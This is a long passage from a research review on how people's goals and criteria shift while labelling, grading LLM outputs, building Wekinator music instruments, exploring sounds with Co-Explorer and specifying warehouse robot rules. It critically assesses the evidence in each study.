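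An earlier CueFlik experiment suggests that the images on screen affect how people label. Some participants saw the whole set of images ranked from best match to worst, while others saw only the best and worst matches. Those who saw only the extremes trained better models, with fewer examples and in less time. Amershi and colleagues suggest that the full ranking exposed people to doubtful images in the middle, where they found small inconsistencies and kept labelling. However, adding images that the program classified with low confidence made no significant difference. Borderline images may distract someone with a clear category, but someone still deciding where the category ends could need them.

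### Criteria drift

Graders can revise both their verdicts and the rules behind them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied people who were writing tests for a language model, a program that generates text. The researchers posted on Twitter and recruited the first nine software practitioners to respond who had built products with such models. The prepared task had a model read 100 tweets, pick out up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each tweet, and write a sentence about each person or thing. The instructions excluded hashtags. Three participants edited the instructions, and one of them changed the task to judging the tweets' sentiment.

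Nine participants thought aloud while using EvalGen, a tool that turns criteria written in ordinary language into automatic checks, for up to 40 minutes. They could choose how to begin. Six started with criteria suggested by EvalGen, one wrote a criterion and then asked for suggestions, and two first graded between five and ten outputs. Participants graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the checks that agreed best with their grades.

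Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which participants needed criteria to grade outputs but learned what their criteria were by grading. They call the resulting changes criteria drift and distinguish two types. In one, a participant saw a new kind of bad output and wanted to add a criterion for it. In the other, the participant kept a criterion but reinterpreted it to fit what the model was producing. They list the same five participants under both types, and their account of the hashtag rule adds a sixth. This participant noticed that some outputs left out the hashtag symbol but still named the brand behind it, and began to wonder whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

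The two participants who started by grading found it very useful, and one of them discovered rules that weren't in the model's instructions. But people who graded first still refined their criteria as they graded more, and some went back to change old grades.

In the clearest case of reinterpretation, two participants began by failing any output in which the model had extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Suppose that each of ten outputs contains three items. In four outputs all three are proper nouns, in four others two are, and in the last two only one is. The first rule passes four outputs and the second passes eight. If the grader changes her rule halfway through, outputs with two proper nouns fail before the change and pass after it, and EvalGen searches for a check that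 agrees with both sets of grades.

At least three different changes could explain the new rule. The participants may never have meant "all" strictly, and realized this when they saw what it excluded. They may have lowered their standard to match what the model could do. Or they may still have wanted only proper nouns, but loosened the rule because a check that most outputs fail is of little use for separating better outputs from worse ones. In that case, their goal for the model stayed the same and only the test changed. Researchers could investigate this by showing the participants a batch from a better model in which every item was a proper noun, and asking whether they would object to a single exception.

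A grader's wish to be consistent can also hide drift. One participant twice marked an output as bad to match earlier grades, despite believing it was acceptable. An analyst looking only at the grades would have seen a stable standard.

### Whether the standard moved or the outputs did

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have changed this, because participants adapted their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, so new outputs would bring new criteria. They compare grading to the work of courts, where standards such as the one for obscenity are never final because new cases keep arriving.

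This is a strong claim to base on nine people and one main task. The observations show that experienced people can change their criteria within 40 minutes, even when software suggests criteria at the start, but not how long the changes continue. A grader who is working out what she wanted all along should need fewer changes with each batch of outputs, while one whose standards depend on the outputs will keep changing them as long as the outputs vary. Counting changes per ten outputs over several hours would help distinguish the two. The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about the task without grading, so some of the changes may have come from further thought unrelated to the outputs.

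In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked people to write criteria for each of three scenarios, first after reading only the request to a language model and again after reading its answer. The participants were experts in nutrition or mathematics teaching, and lay users who had sought an expert's help in those fields. Five language models also generated criteria at both stages.

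The researchers confirmed that criteria drifted between the stages. Criteria from all three sources also converged once an answer was available, because they all came to refer to features explicitly present in it. At the second stage, the experts wrote criteria in response to errors in the answer, while the lay users responded to gaps. But the experts had often produced their criteria when they read the request, before seeing an answer. Drift therefore doesn't fully explain where criteria come from, at least for people who know the subject well.

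The convergence makes it harder to show that people revised their goals. If a dietitian reads an answer that includes a shopping list and then writes a criterion about shopping lists, she may have learned that she wants one, or she may equally have written about the list because it was on the page. The language models' criteria also moved towards what was on the page, and there is little reason to think that a change in anyone's goals caused this. A criterion that appears only after the grader has seen an output is therefore weak evidence of a new goal unless the grader still holds it after seeing a different output. Szymanski and colleagues warn that, in practice, criteria can become fitted to a flawed response. This danger is clearest when language models write the criteria by themselves, since their criteria, unlike the people's, did not respond to errors or gaps.

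Everyone in that study saw the request before the answer, so the study can't separate the effect of the particular answer from the effect of thinking about the task again. An order test could separate them. Half the graders would start with a batch of mostly good outputs and half with a batch of mostly poor ones, then they would swap batches and finish by grading the same new set. A lasting effect of the outputs seen first would show up as more lenient grading of the final set by those who began with the poor outputs.

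### Revision, forgetting and carelessness

A changed label in a repeat-labelling study can have three main causes. The labeller may have revised her idea of the category, forgotten how she handled a borderline case and decided it afresh, or been careless in either session. These causes leave different traces, but some traces are visible only if the experiment includes more than two plain rounds of labels.

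| Cause | Which items change | Direction of the changes | Her response to a reminder of her earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Scattered ones, including easy ones | Both ways about equally | She corrects the slip |
| Forgetting | Whole groups of borderline items | One way within a group, either way between groups | She often returns to the earlier rule |
| Goal revision | Whichever items the new idea affects | Often mostly one way | She rejects the earlier rule |

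Repeat labelling is best at identifying carelessness. The symmetry test already rules out slips that are equally common in both sessions. It can't rule out that a labeller was tired in the second session and pressed "no" whenever she was unsure, but repeating a few items within each session would reveal this. If she agreed with herself on 94% of the pages she saw twice in one afternoon and on 82% after four weeks, carelessness alone would be a poor explanation for the difference. The afternoon figure is probably too high, though, because she would remember some of her answers.

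Forgetting is harder to separate from revision, and it may account for some of the six significant results among the nine experts. The test treats each changed page as an independent event, but one fresh decision about a borderline case can change many pages together. Suppose a labeller changes 37 labels. Of these, 22 are slips, split evenly between the two directions, and the other 15 are pages of one borderline type that she accepted the first time and rejected the second. That makes 26 changes from accept to reject and 11 from reject to accept. The statistic is 6.1, well above the threshold, but she may have no settled view on those 15 pages and might accept them all again next month.

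Tags from structured labelling would help, because they preserve the labeller's earlier rule as well as her labels. After the second session, a researcher could show her the old tag and ask which rule she stands by. People like to appear consistent, as did the participant who graded against his or her own judgement, so she may choose her old rule for that reason even if she now prefers the new one.

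A third session avoids this problem because it doesn't require the labeller to explain anything. If her probability of saying yes to each page is the same in all three sessions, then half the pages that changed between the first and second should change back in the third. This would be the case if she was careless, or if she forgot her earlier decisions and judged the borderline cases afresh each time. If she made a lasting revision, most of the changed pages should keep their second label. The comparison needs many types of borderline page, because with only one or two, a single decision can greatly change the count. Even a clear result would not show whether she had discovered her new view or constructed it.

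## Observation of people training systems for their own work

In most of the labelling and grading studies, the researchers chose the task, so participants could revise only how they judged it. People who train a system for their own work can also change what the system is for. Some of the most detailed accounts come from music, because a composer building an instrument can decide which gesture should make which sound and change her mind at any time.

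### How Wekinator turns gestures into sound

Wekinator is a free program for building musical instruments by demonstration. Its developer describes it in *Real-time Human Interaction with Supervised Learning Algorithms for Music Composition and Performance* (Fiebrink, 2011). The user chooses the settings of a sound synthesiser, then performs the gesture that should produce that sound while Wekinator records it. A webcam, game controller or tilt sensor turns the gesture into a stream of numbers, which the program stores with the sound settings. After recording a few examples, the user starts a learning algorithm that fits a function from gestures to settings. The user can then play the instrument, listen to the result, add or delete examples, and train it again.

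For an instrument whose sound changes continuously, the algorithm is a neural network. Suppose a composer gives it two examples, holding her laptop flat for a pitch of 200 hertz and tilting it fully forward for 600. Halfway between, the network might produce 400 hertz, but it could also produce 550, because the two examples don't determine the pitch there. Many of the composers who used Wekinator controlled a synthesiser with twelve or more settings that affect one another, so positions between their examples could produce sounds they had never heard. For separate sounds, such as four drum beats, the user trains a classifier, which sorts each gesture into one of a fixed number of classes.

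In Fiebrink's study of students, retraining took an average of 11.5 seconds for the neural networks and 0.2 seconds for the classifiers, so a user who changes her mind loses little time. She also decides when the model updates, so she knows which version she is reacting to.

### Composers, students and a cellist

*Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) reports three studies of Wekinator users. In one, seven composers at Princeton met for three hours a week over ten weeks. They tried the software in their own projects and suggested improvements, which the developers made between meetings. The researchers took notes and gave the composers a questionnaire at the end.

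Another study followed 21 students on a laptop-orchestra course. Each built two instruments, a continuous one meant to be musically expressive and a classifier meant to recognise gestures reliably. The students chose their own gestures. The software logged their actions, and they answered 12 short questions about the work.

The remaining study observed a professional cellist and composer. Her bow had sensors for its motion, tilt and grip, and she trained eight classifiers to label features of her playing such as bow speed and direction. She rated every version of each classifier from 1 to 10, and the researchers filmed the sessions.

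Few of the composers began with a complete plan. Of the five who described their approach in detail, only one sometimes had a specific link between gesture and sound in mind. The other four matched a few sounds they liked with different gestures, then explored the sounds the network produced for gestures in between. The developers added a way to save a sound found while playing and add it to the training examples, so a sound found by chance in one version could become a requirement for the next. Some requirements were firm from the beginning, though. Several composers made sure that one gesture would reliably produce silence.

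These composers had few definite requests to revise, so they were mostly forming a goal. It is unclear from their accounts whether they developed a taste for the new sounds or found sounds that suited tastes they already had.

Fiebrink and colleagues report that 19 students had clear ideas before they built the classifier, and 8 before they built the expressive instrument. Twelve students later said that they had changed their minds about which gestures to use. Some did so because their first attempts had failed, and others because the model did something unexpectedly useful with a new gesture. Fiebrink and colleagues give only one total for both reasons, although the two reasons have quite different implications.

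### Changes to the goal and changes to the request

In the clearest case of an unexpected result replacing a plan, a student was training a drum machine to respond to the tilt of a laptop. The model began to select beats by how far the laptop tilted, regardless of direction. One beat played when the laptop was still, another when it tilted slightly and a third when it tilted a lot. The student wrote, "I hadn't really thought to do this initially", but decided to keep it. A learning system designed to follow the original plan would have tried to correct this behaviour as an error.

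Another student at first wanted the expressive instrument to work exactly as planned, but while building it came to care more that it was controllable and "generated awesome sounds I would never have thought of".

People may ask a system to do less after it fails, even if what they would ideally like hasn't changed. One student wanted to select among four drum beats by changing the laptop's position. The student tried holding the laptop level for the fourth beat, then tilting it left. Each time, two or three of the other beats stopped working, and the model's accuracy on examples held back from training was usually about 50%. The student dropped the fourth beat in exchange for a much more accurate model.

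This student may have wanted four beats throughout and accepted three as a compromise. If the student gladly accepted a version in which all four worked, that would suggest that the request had changed but the goal had not. The student with the tilting laptop might turn down a working version of the original plan, because the accidental one had become more attractive. Fiebrink describes both cases as changing goals, but a learning system should treat them differently. It should offer the fourth beat again if a better algorithm makes it possible, but keep the tilting drum machine as it is.

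People may also ask for more once a system works. After the cellist built a classifier that recognised three bow speeds well, she decided to try five. She may have wanted five from the start but doubted that it was possible, or she may have seen a use for the finer scale only after the first version worked. Fiebrink and colleagues attribute the change to what she had learned about the models' abilities and to her sense of what would be useful in practice.

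Some users changed how they planned to play instead of changing the model. They looked for gestures that gave good results, practised them, and stopped caring about gestures they wouldn't use on stage. Fiebrink and colleagues describe this as users adjusting the costs of errors to favour the model. Suppose a classifier recognises nine out of ten equally common gestures. If the musician drops the tenth from her piece, the classifier's accuracy on the gestures she uses rises from 90% to 100% without retraining.

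Twelve students changed their gestures, but an unknown number of them kept the same musical aims. A student who needs three beats on cue may not care which movements trigger them. If she replaces a sideways tilt with a forward one, she changes what the system has to recognise, but not the music she wants to make.

### Better examples for the same goal

The students made many changes to their training data without changing their goals. Ten of the 21 said they had learned to record examples that expressed their intentions more clearly. One advised exaggerating positions for the motion sensor ("tilt all the way, as opposed to only halfway"). Another deleted and rerecorded examples until the colours in front of the webcam contrasted strongly enough. Some also learned, without being taught, to record roughly equal numbers of examples for each class.

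The cellist adapted her approach to the difficulty of the problem. For easy problems, she varied the string, bow position and speed so that the classifier would work under all these conditions. For hard ones, she started by varying only the feature she wanted the classifier to recognise. These are shifts in strategy, because she could be equally clear about the classifier she wanted in both cases.

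The cellist's most informative mistake involved two bouncing bow strokes, spiccato and ricochet. The classifier kept confusing them, so she examined her technique and found that her spiccato was too similar to her ricochet. Correcting it improved both the classifier and the sound of her cello. The fault was in her demonstrations, and she still wanted the classifier to tell the two strokes apart.

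Her ratings show how easily a researcher could mistake better data for a change in standards. For the six tasks in which she had trained at least three versions, Fiebrink and colleagues compared her rating of each version with its cross-validation accuracy, which measures how well a model predicts examples held back from its own training set. In four of the tasks, the correlation was negative, between −0.44 and −0.74, so she tended to give higher ratings to versions with lower measured accuracy.

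Some of her early training sets were wrong but easy to learn. In one, she had mislabelled every example of a class, and the algorithm fitted the wrong labels easily. In others, she had probably changed strings along with the kind of bowing she meant to teach, so the model learned to recognise the string. The accuracy score measured how well the models matched these flawed examples, but she judged them by what she wanted them to do, so a difference between her judgement and the score does not show that she had started to want something other than accuracy. Once she had corrected the examples, she gave the final models in all four tasks a 10.

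A session log alone is not enough to distinguish a student who has changed goals from one who is starting over with the same goal. Fiebrink reports that students sometimes deleted all their examples because the training had become muddled, but a student who wanted something new might do the same. The researchers could tell these cases apart only because they also had the students' written explanations.

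### Two buttons and an unclear target

A Wekinator user has to demonstrate something, even if it's only a rough start. In *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2021), Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues wanted to help sound designers who could recognise an interesting sound but could not yet describe or demonstrate the one they were looking for. They worked with 14 people, including composers, musicians, sound designers and teachers. Four took part in a pilot study, 12 took part in a later workshop, and two attended both.

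In the pilot, a software agent controlled 12 hidden settings of a synthesiser. Each had three levels, so there were 531,441 possible sounds. At each step, the agent moved one setting by one level and played the result. The participant then pressed a plus or minus button. She was told to press plus when the agent moved closer to a sound she enjoyed, and minus when it moved away.

All four participants soon used the buttons for other purposes. One sometimes pressed a button to see whether anything would change, "without any justification at all". Another used minus to mean "change sound". Two noticed that liking a sound less than the previous one was different from disliking it altogether, but they had only one minus button for both. Three participants pressed a button every 2.6 seconds on average, and about 45% of their presses were positive. The fourth pressed every 0.9 seconds, and only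 17% were positive. An algorithm that takes these presses literally would treat the fourth participant as disliking most sounds.

Another possible reason for the odd presses is that the agent was hard to teach. Each participant tried three versions of it. One always acted on the feedback, one did so half the time, and one ignored it and moved at random. Participants spent 5.9 minutes with each version and pressed a button every 2.6 seconds, so they gave each version about 136 pieces of feedback for half a million sounds. Three of the four could not tell the versions apart. All four complained that the agents did not always react properly, and one said that "you convince yourself that the machine helps you". Even someone with a clear target might press buttons erratically if the buttons seemed to do nothing. The pilot is therefore better evidence that people use feedback for several purposes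 than that they lack a goal.

### Dropping the single goal

Scurto and colleagues concluded that someone exploring sounds may not produce one goal-directed stream of feedback. She may have several goals, make mistakes, treat the agent as a social partner or try to provoke a surprise. This was a reason to replace the pilot's algorithm, Sarsa, which learns from the total reward that should follow a move. Sarsa values a move as

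r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the feedback on the move itself, the later terms are the feedback expected on the moves after it, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later feedback count for less. Suppose a move leads to a harsh sound that gets a minus, followed by three sounds that each get a plus. With γ at 0.9, the move is worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 1.4, so the agent should make it. This is sensible if the user wants to reach the sounds beyond the harsh one. If she has lost interest in them, the agent is putting her through an unpleasant sound for nothing.

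The new prototype, Co-Explorer, uses an adapted form of Deep TAMER, an algorithm designed for human feedback. Deep TAMER predicts only how the user will respond to the move itself. In this example it predicts −1, so the agent would avoid the move unless it was exploring. The algorithm no longer depends on all the feedback being directed towards a single goal.

Old feedback can still mislead the algorithm. If the user liked a move ten minutes ago and dislikes it now, the algorithm learns from both responses and its prediction falls between them. Co-Explorer therefore lets her erase the agent's memory and start again, but she has to notice that her earlier feedback is out of date. Erasing the memory also removes any feedback that still applies.

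Co-Explorer controls ten settings with a hundred levels each, and it can keep changing the sound without waiting for feedback. Users give feedback by telling the agent to continue or avoid its current direction, or by marking a whole region of sounds as interesting or uninteresting. Separate commands send the agent back to an earlier sound, make it jump to an unexplored region, or start and stop its movement, but don't affect what it learns. Users who only want a different sound can therefore ask for one without teaching the agent that the current one is bad. They can also turn the synthesiser's knobs themselves.

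Even with the extra controls, the meaning of a press was not always clear. In the workshop's opening task, participants had 25 minutes to explore a set of sounds, then selected five that represented its range. They gave between 54 and 1,489 pieces of directional feedback. One participant used it "without any value judgement", to look for another direction. Another hesitated to give feedback when the agent seemed to be heading the right way, because he wanted to see where it would go. Two found it counter-intuitive to mark a region as uninteresting, and one of them feared losing access to part of the sound space. Users who gave no negative feedback may therefore have liked the sound, been waiting, or wanted to keep an option open.

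### Letting the agent lead

In the workshop's second task, participants had 30 minutes to create two sounds for each of four assigned pictures. The assignment did not specify which sounds would suit them. Scurto and colleagues plotted how the synthesiser's settings changed over time. Large jumps usually meant that the user had taken control, while continuous paths meant that the agent was exploring.

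Some participants kept control by jumping between regions, saving promising sounds, and then making variations by hand or with short runs of the agent. One said that her job required quick results and that she could not spend long "listening to the agent wandering around". Others let the agent run for long periods and steered it with occasional feedback. One of them said that instead of looking for the best sound, he let himself "be pushed around". Several participants moved between the two approaches.

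A participant who follows the agent hasn't necessarily changed her goal, because she may have had no particular sound in mind. Seven participants kept all four pictures in front of them, and one of these described hearing a sound and then realising that it might fit one of the pictures. Three others worked on one picture at a time. The sounds they rejected are easier to interpret, since they were at least trying to match a known picture.

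Three participants erased the agent's memory when they moved to a picture with a different atmosphere, which suggests that they knew their earlier feedback no longer applied. Four never erased it, but their aims may still have changed. One of them deliberately looked for sounds for all four pictures within the same sonic landscape.

Giving up the single goal also made the agent harder to evaluate. Scurto and colleagues knew of no way to measure how well it had learned from someone who was still exploring. In a separate experiment, 14 people compared directing Co-Explorer with turning ordinary knobs. They rated Co-Explorer higher on qualities such as inventiveness and excitement, and the knobs higher on clarity and efficiency. These opinions don't establish whether the agent helped anyone find a sound that suited them better than the one they first had in mind.

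### How far the evidence extends

The work in these studies was realistic. The students were preparing for a concert where they had to perform with systems they had built, and two of the composers used their projects in publicly performed pieces. The student with the drum machine changed the plan without being told to and explained which behaviour prompted the change, a detail that a count of reversed labels couldn't provide.

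The samples are small, however, and consist mostly of people who make music with computers. The Wekinator studies also involved the people who built the software, and one of the seven composers, Trueman, was a co-author of the paper. These limitations cast little doubt on whether a particular event happened, but they make the composers a poor basis for estimating how often other people revise their goals.

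Creative work also leaves more room for exploration than many robot tasks do. A composer may decide to keep a strange sound, but people are unlikely to come to prefer a robot's mistakes, such as spilling coffee. The Wekinator studies offer some evidence for this because their tasks allowed different amounts of freedom. The composers had the most, and many had no fixed plan. The cellist had to follow established distinctions between bow strokes, and Fiebrink and colleagues describe her changes of goal as more subtle. The students building classifiers fell in between. Their stated aim was reliability and most began with clear ideas, yet many still changed them. People can therefore revise their goals without an open-ended artistic brief, although these students could easily choose new gestures. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies involved few people and the tasks differed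 in other ways too.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers did not ask the students to write down their planned gestures before building the instruments. The students described their original ideas only afterward. Someone who has just found a pleasing effect may remember her first plan as vaguer than it was, or as more definite because a clear change of mind makes a better story. Students also received credit for thoughtful answers, which gave them a reason to look for something they had learned. Fiebrink found their answers about whether their strategy had stayed fixed too unclear to compare statistically. The cellist's ratings and the film of her sessions are better evidence because they record her reactions to each version as she tested it.

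Recent projects with artists and physical robots describe the creative process in detail, but they also lack a record of what the artists wanted beforehand. In *Somatic Safety* (2025), dancers improvised with two robot arms that mirrored each other, and they could record and replay the movements. The team of four professional dancers and eight researchers set no specific research questions in advance. They later reviewed 60 video clips and chose 13 for closer analysis. This method can show how a dancer responds to an unexpected movement, but the study has no earlier statement of what she wanted from the robot.

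*Theatre in the Loop* (2025) describes two workshops in which a director guided puppeteers as they improvised expressive gestures for a robot. They produced a library of movements annotated with emotions, but the hardware sometimes limited what the robot could express. A finished gesture may therefore reflect the director's original idea, a new one that arose in rehearsal, or the nearest movement the robot could make. *Alter-Art* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which a robot's malfunctions prompted artists to explore. As with the drum machine, a fault can become appealing, but people can explore it without adopting it as their new goal.

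Outside creative work, *PRISM-X* (2026) shows how researchers can keep an earlier statement and use it later. In 2023, people wrote instructions for how they wanted an AI language model to behave. About 22 months later, the researchers showed 530 of them their own text, and 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. The researchers also invited them to edit it. The average edit was 57 characters, but the amount of editing varied widely (standard deviation 105).

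The high agreement doesn't show that goals are equally stable when someone is training a robot. A general description of good behaviour can still apply after many details change, and people may endorse their old words partly to seem consistent. But the researchers didn't have to rely on anyone's memory of what she had wanted in 2023. Researchers could use the same method with instrument builders in an afternoon. They could ask each person to describe the planned instrument before training, then offer her working versions of both the original plan and the final one.

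## Robot studies that compare first requests with later choices

Some robot experiments record what people first ask for, because the robot needs instructions before it can do anything. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), 31 people drew traffic rules for a warehouse robot and then chose between routes, some of which broke the rules. The experimenters saved the rules, so nobody had to remember what they had first asked for. Other researchers have recorded people demonstrating a task to a robot arm or driving a car, then asked them which motion or driving style they liked best. Researchers who study exoskeletons, powered braces that help a person move, have measured the same person's preferred setting several times.

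### Traffic rules for a warehouse robot

Wilde and colleagues based their map on a real industrial facility, with loading docks, storage areas, an assembly line and places where many people walk. A simulated robot had to carry material between these areas. Participants could set rules by drawing one-way and two-way roads, zones for the robot to avoid, and zones where it had to drive at half speed. The researchers told them that the robot could already avoid obstacles and needed no rules, and that the rules were for guiding it as they preferred. Participants drew between 10 and 38 rules, with an average of 21.

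Participants then made up to 20 choices, each between two routes for the same trip. The screen showed each route's duration and the prohibitions it broke. One was the best route so far for that trip and the other was new. If the participant picked the new route, it became the best so far. The session, including practice on a smaller map, took about an hour.

Most of the participants (24) were from one university's engineering faculty, though only six had a background in robot motion or urban planning. Ten had used the system once before, some in a pilot study.

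### How one choice changes the weights

The learner treats the user as someone who adds up the cost of each route, P, and picks the cheaper one:

C(P) = t(P) + w₁φ₁(P) + w₂φ₂(P) + …

Here t(P) is the travel time in seconds. The software divides the map into short segments, and φ₁(P) is the number of segments on which the route breaks rule 1. The weight w₁ is the extra travel time the user would accept to avoid one such segment. Roads also carry a negative weight, which favors routes that use them in the right direction. Users never state these weights, so the learner has to infer them from users' choices.

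Suppose one route takes 100 seconds and obeys every rule, while another takes 70 seconds but crosses one segment of a zone that the user wanted the robot to avoid. If each crossed segment counts as w extra seconds, the routes total 100 and 70 + w. If the user accepts the faster route, w is at most 30, and if she rejects it, w is at least 30. Had the faster route crossed three segments, accepting it would have implied that 3w is at most 30, so w is at most 10 seconds per segment.

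Later choices narrow the range. Another trip might take 60 seconds around the same zone or 48 seconds through one segment of it. If the user accepted the first shortcut but rejects this one, her weight lies between 12 and 30 seconds. All trips share the same weights, so her answers can also change the robot's route on a trip she has never seen.

A choice is harder to interpret when a route breaks two rules. If the user rejects a route that would save 30 seconds, the learner can infer only that the weights of the two rules add up to at least 30. The user may care a great deal about one rule and hardly at all about the other. Some participants said they had turned down such routes because of the rule they cared about, and would have accepted breaking the minor rule alone.

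The algorithm starts with the strictest reading of the rules, giving each prohibition a weight equal to the total travel time of all segments on the map, so no shortcut could be worth a violation. It then looks for trips on which an alternative route would save a lot of time, samples five at random, and shows the user the one with the largest saving. At the end, several sets of weights usually still fit the user's answers, and Wilde and colleagues take the set with the highest total.

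This version of the method does not allow for noise. If the user accepts the 30-second saving above but later refuses to cross the same segment for a 40-second saving, no weight can fit both answers. Such contradictions appeared for 4 of the 31 participants. This is a minimum, because the algorithm stops asking about a trip once the remaining weights all lead to the same route, and contradictions could show up only between trips. The contradictions may have come from slips, changes of mind or concerns that the cost formula leaves out.

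Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, describe a version that allows for some inconsistent choices. If the learner assumes that the user follows her weights 80% of the time, accepting the shortcut might raise the probability that w is at most 30 from 50% to 80%, rather than to 100%. But the weights still don't change. The researchers point out that if an operator wants the robot to stay out of an area on certain weekdays, the operator's choices would look erratic under this model.

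### What the participants accepted

Thirty of the 31 people accepted at least one alternative. On average, the alternative won 44% of the choices, and people replaced the initial route in 62% of the trips they saw. The robot became faster as a result, but also a little harder to predict:

| Average over all participants | First rules | After the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time, relative to a robot with no rules | 1.81 | 1.55 |
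| Spread of that ratio between people (standard deviation) | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Freedom of movement, relative to a robot with no rules | 0.88 | 0.91 |

A trip that would take 100 seconds without rules took about 181 seconds under the first rules and 155 after the choices. This 14% reduction in travel time removed about a third of the delay caused by the rules. Some of the remaining delay comes from rules that people wanted to keep. The rest may come from the limit of 20 choices and from using the highest weights that still fitted.

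The last row of the table measures how many options the robot has at each point on the map, taking their costs into account. Having more options makes the robot's movements less predictable to the people working around it. The screen listed travel times and broken prohibitions, so participants could easily see how much speed they gained, but it didn't show how much predictability they lost.

People with more elaborate rules replaced more of the initial routes. The correlation was 0.51 with the number of rules and 0.60 with the number of constraints in the cost formula, where a two-way road counts as four. Wilde and colleagues take this as a sign that people with many rules hadn't realised how much the rules would slow the robot. That is plausible, but a simpler reason may be that someone who draws 38 rules is more likely than someone who draws 10 to include a few she barely cares about, even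 if she understands all their effects.

The slowest specifications also improved the most. Wilde and colleagues report a correlation of −0.88 between a person's initial time ratio and the change in it. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the change is calculated from the initial ratio. Given the spreads in the table, the correlation would be about −0.89 even if people's final ratios were unrelated to their initial ones.

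The 21 novices and 10 repeat users accepted alternatives at nearly the same rate, but the novices' choices saved more time. How much the first rules slowed the robot varied more among novices, although the typical slowdown was about the same in both groups. After the choices, the two groups' results were much more alike. The number of constraints was linked to acceptance more strongly among novices than in the whole group, but there was no such link among repeat users.

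Wilde and colleagues conclude that the repeat users understood the effects of their rules better and drew them more carefully. If so, one earlier session taught people something that carried over to a new set of rules. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, and people who return for a second study may be more careful anyway. With only ten people, the disappearance of a correlation is also weak evidence.

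### Whether anyone's goal changed

Accepting a route that breaks a rule suggests a change of mind only if the user meant the rule to be absolute. The instructions described an avoidance zone as a place where robot traffic was undesired, and the interface gave users no way to say how strongly they objected to it. A participant could have thought from the start that keeping the robot out of the storage area was worth 20 seconds but not 60. The algorithm treated her rule as an absolute ban, and her later choices corrected that. In terms of the mug example, she filled in a vague request, and what she wanted may never have changed.

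The cost formula also assumes a fixed goal, since its true weights are hidden but constant. The "revision" that Wilde and colleagues describe is therefore a change to the specification rather than the goal. By their account, users accepted the routes because they had been unaware of the impact of their rules. Almost any theory of preference would predict that people choose differently once they know that a rule adds a minute to a trip.

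The procedure could also loosen the rules but not tighten them. The weights began at their maximum and no answer could raise them, so a participant who decided halfway through that the loading docks needed a stricter rule could not say so. The choice of trips also biased the comparison, because the algorithm searched for those where breaking a rule would save the most time. A faster robot is therefore the expected result whenever people accept some of the alternatives, whatever their reasons.

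Random answers would have produced similar acceptance rates. Someone who tossed a coin would pick the alternative half the time and would almost certainly accept at least one alternative in 20 choices. She would replace the initial route in half of the trips that came up once and three-quarters of those that came up twice, which is not far from the observed rates of 44% and 62%. Some set of weights fitted the answers of 27 participants, but this is weak evidence of careful choice, because many of them had more weights than answers, which makes a fit easy to find. The reasons that participants gave and the correlation with the number of rules do suggest that they were choosing deliberately. A simulation of random users going through the same procedure would show how much of the improvement depends on deliberate choice.

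Wilde and colleagues do not describe a control group or a delayed retest. Without a control group, we can't know how many rules people would have dropped after simply thinking about the map for another twenty minutes. A useful comparison would have one group redraw their rules after a break and another draw them with travel times on the screen from the start. If people who can see the times draw rules that slow the robot by about 55%, as the final specifications in the study did, then the missing information explains the revisions without assuming that anyone's values changed.

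A retest would show whether the revisions last. A week later, each participant could draw new rules on the same blank map. Someone who no longer wants the robot to avoid the storage area should leave that zone out. If she draws it again, she may have accepted the shortcut only because the screen showed a 30-second saving next to it. She may also have no better way of saying "avoid this if it doesn't take too long", so the interface would need to let her add a time limit to each zone.

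Reversing the starting point would test whether the order of the choices affects the weights people settle on. Half the participants would begin with the fastest routes, which ignore all the rules, and the algorithm would offer them slower routes that broke fewer. A user with a settled weight of 20 seconds should end up near 20 from either direction. If the people who started with fast routes settled on much lower weights, this would suggest that they constructed their weights while choosing. The researchers would have to compare the range of weights that each group's answers allowed, rather than a single final value. If both groups' answers showed only that a weight lay between 12 and 30 seconds, taking the highest value for one group and the lowest for the other would produce an 18-second gap, even though the answers were consistent with the same weight.

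The most suggestive sign of revision is that almost half of the participants said they wanted to change their specification during the choices, which they could not do. Wilde and colleagues think that these participants found it hard to imagine how all their rules would work together. Some may have wanted to correct a badly drawn zone, and others to remove or add a rule. Such edits would be better evidence of revision than choices between two routes, because participants would start them themselves and could make the rules stricter as well as looser. Editing would also have helped those who were frustrated at having to choose between two routes they disliked.

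Participants rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour after each phase, and the average hardly changed, staying between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10. Participants who had set more constraints tended to be more critical of their rules after the choices (correlation −0.65). This fits the idea that they had learned how large the rules' drawbacks were. Most participants, though, seem to have considered the shortcuts they accepted compatible with a good set of rules.

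### Demonstrations that people don't want copied

A teacher's demonstration of a task is also a first request, and learning software built for a fixed goal treats it as a good example of what she wants. Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera (2026) tested this with a robot arm and household tasks such as putting a dish in a dishwasher and closing the door. After each demonstration, the software generated versions of the motion that traded off several objectives, including smoothness. It offered versions from the Pareto front, where no version can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. In the first study, 10 people chose from a limited set of options. In the second, 20 people used an interface to explore the possibilities more freely.

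According to the publisher's summary, *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (ELSP) found that people wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves, and that they had no general preference for humanlike motion. Preferences also differed between people and between tasks, especially for smoothness.

A person's first request and later choice can differ even when her goal hasn't changed. She may have wanted a smooth motion all along but lacked the skill to demonstrate it. In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, a perfectly smooth path may not have been among her options. A learner that ignores this will infer that she prefers clumsy motion, and when she later picks a smoother version, she will seem to have changed her mind.

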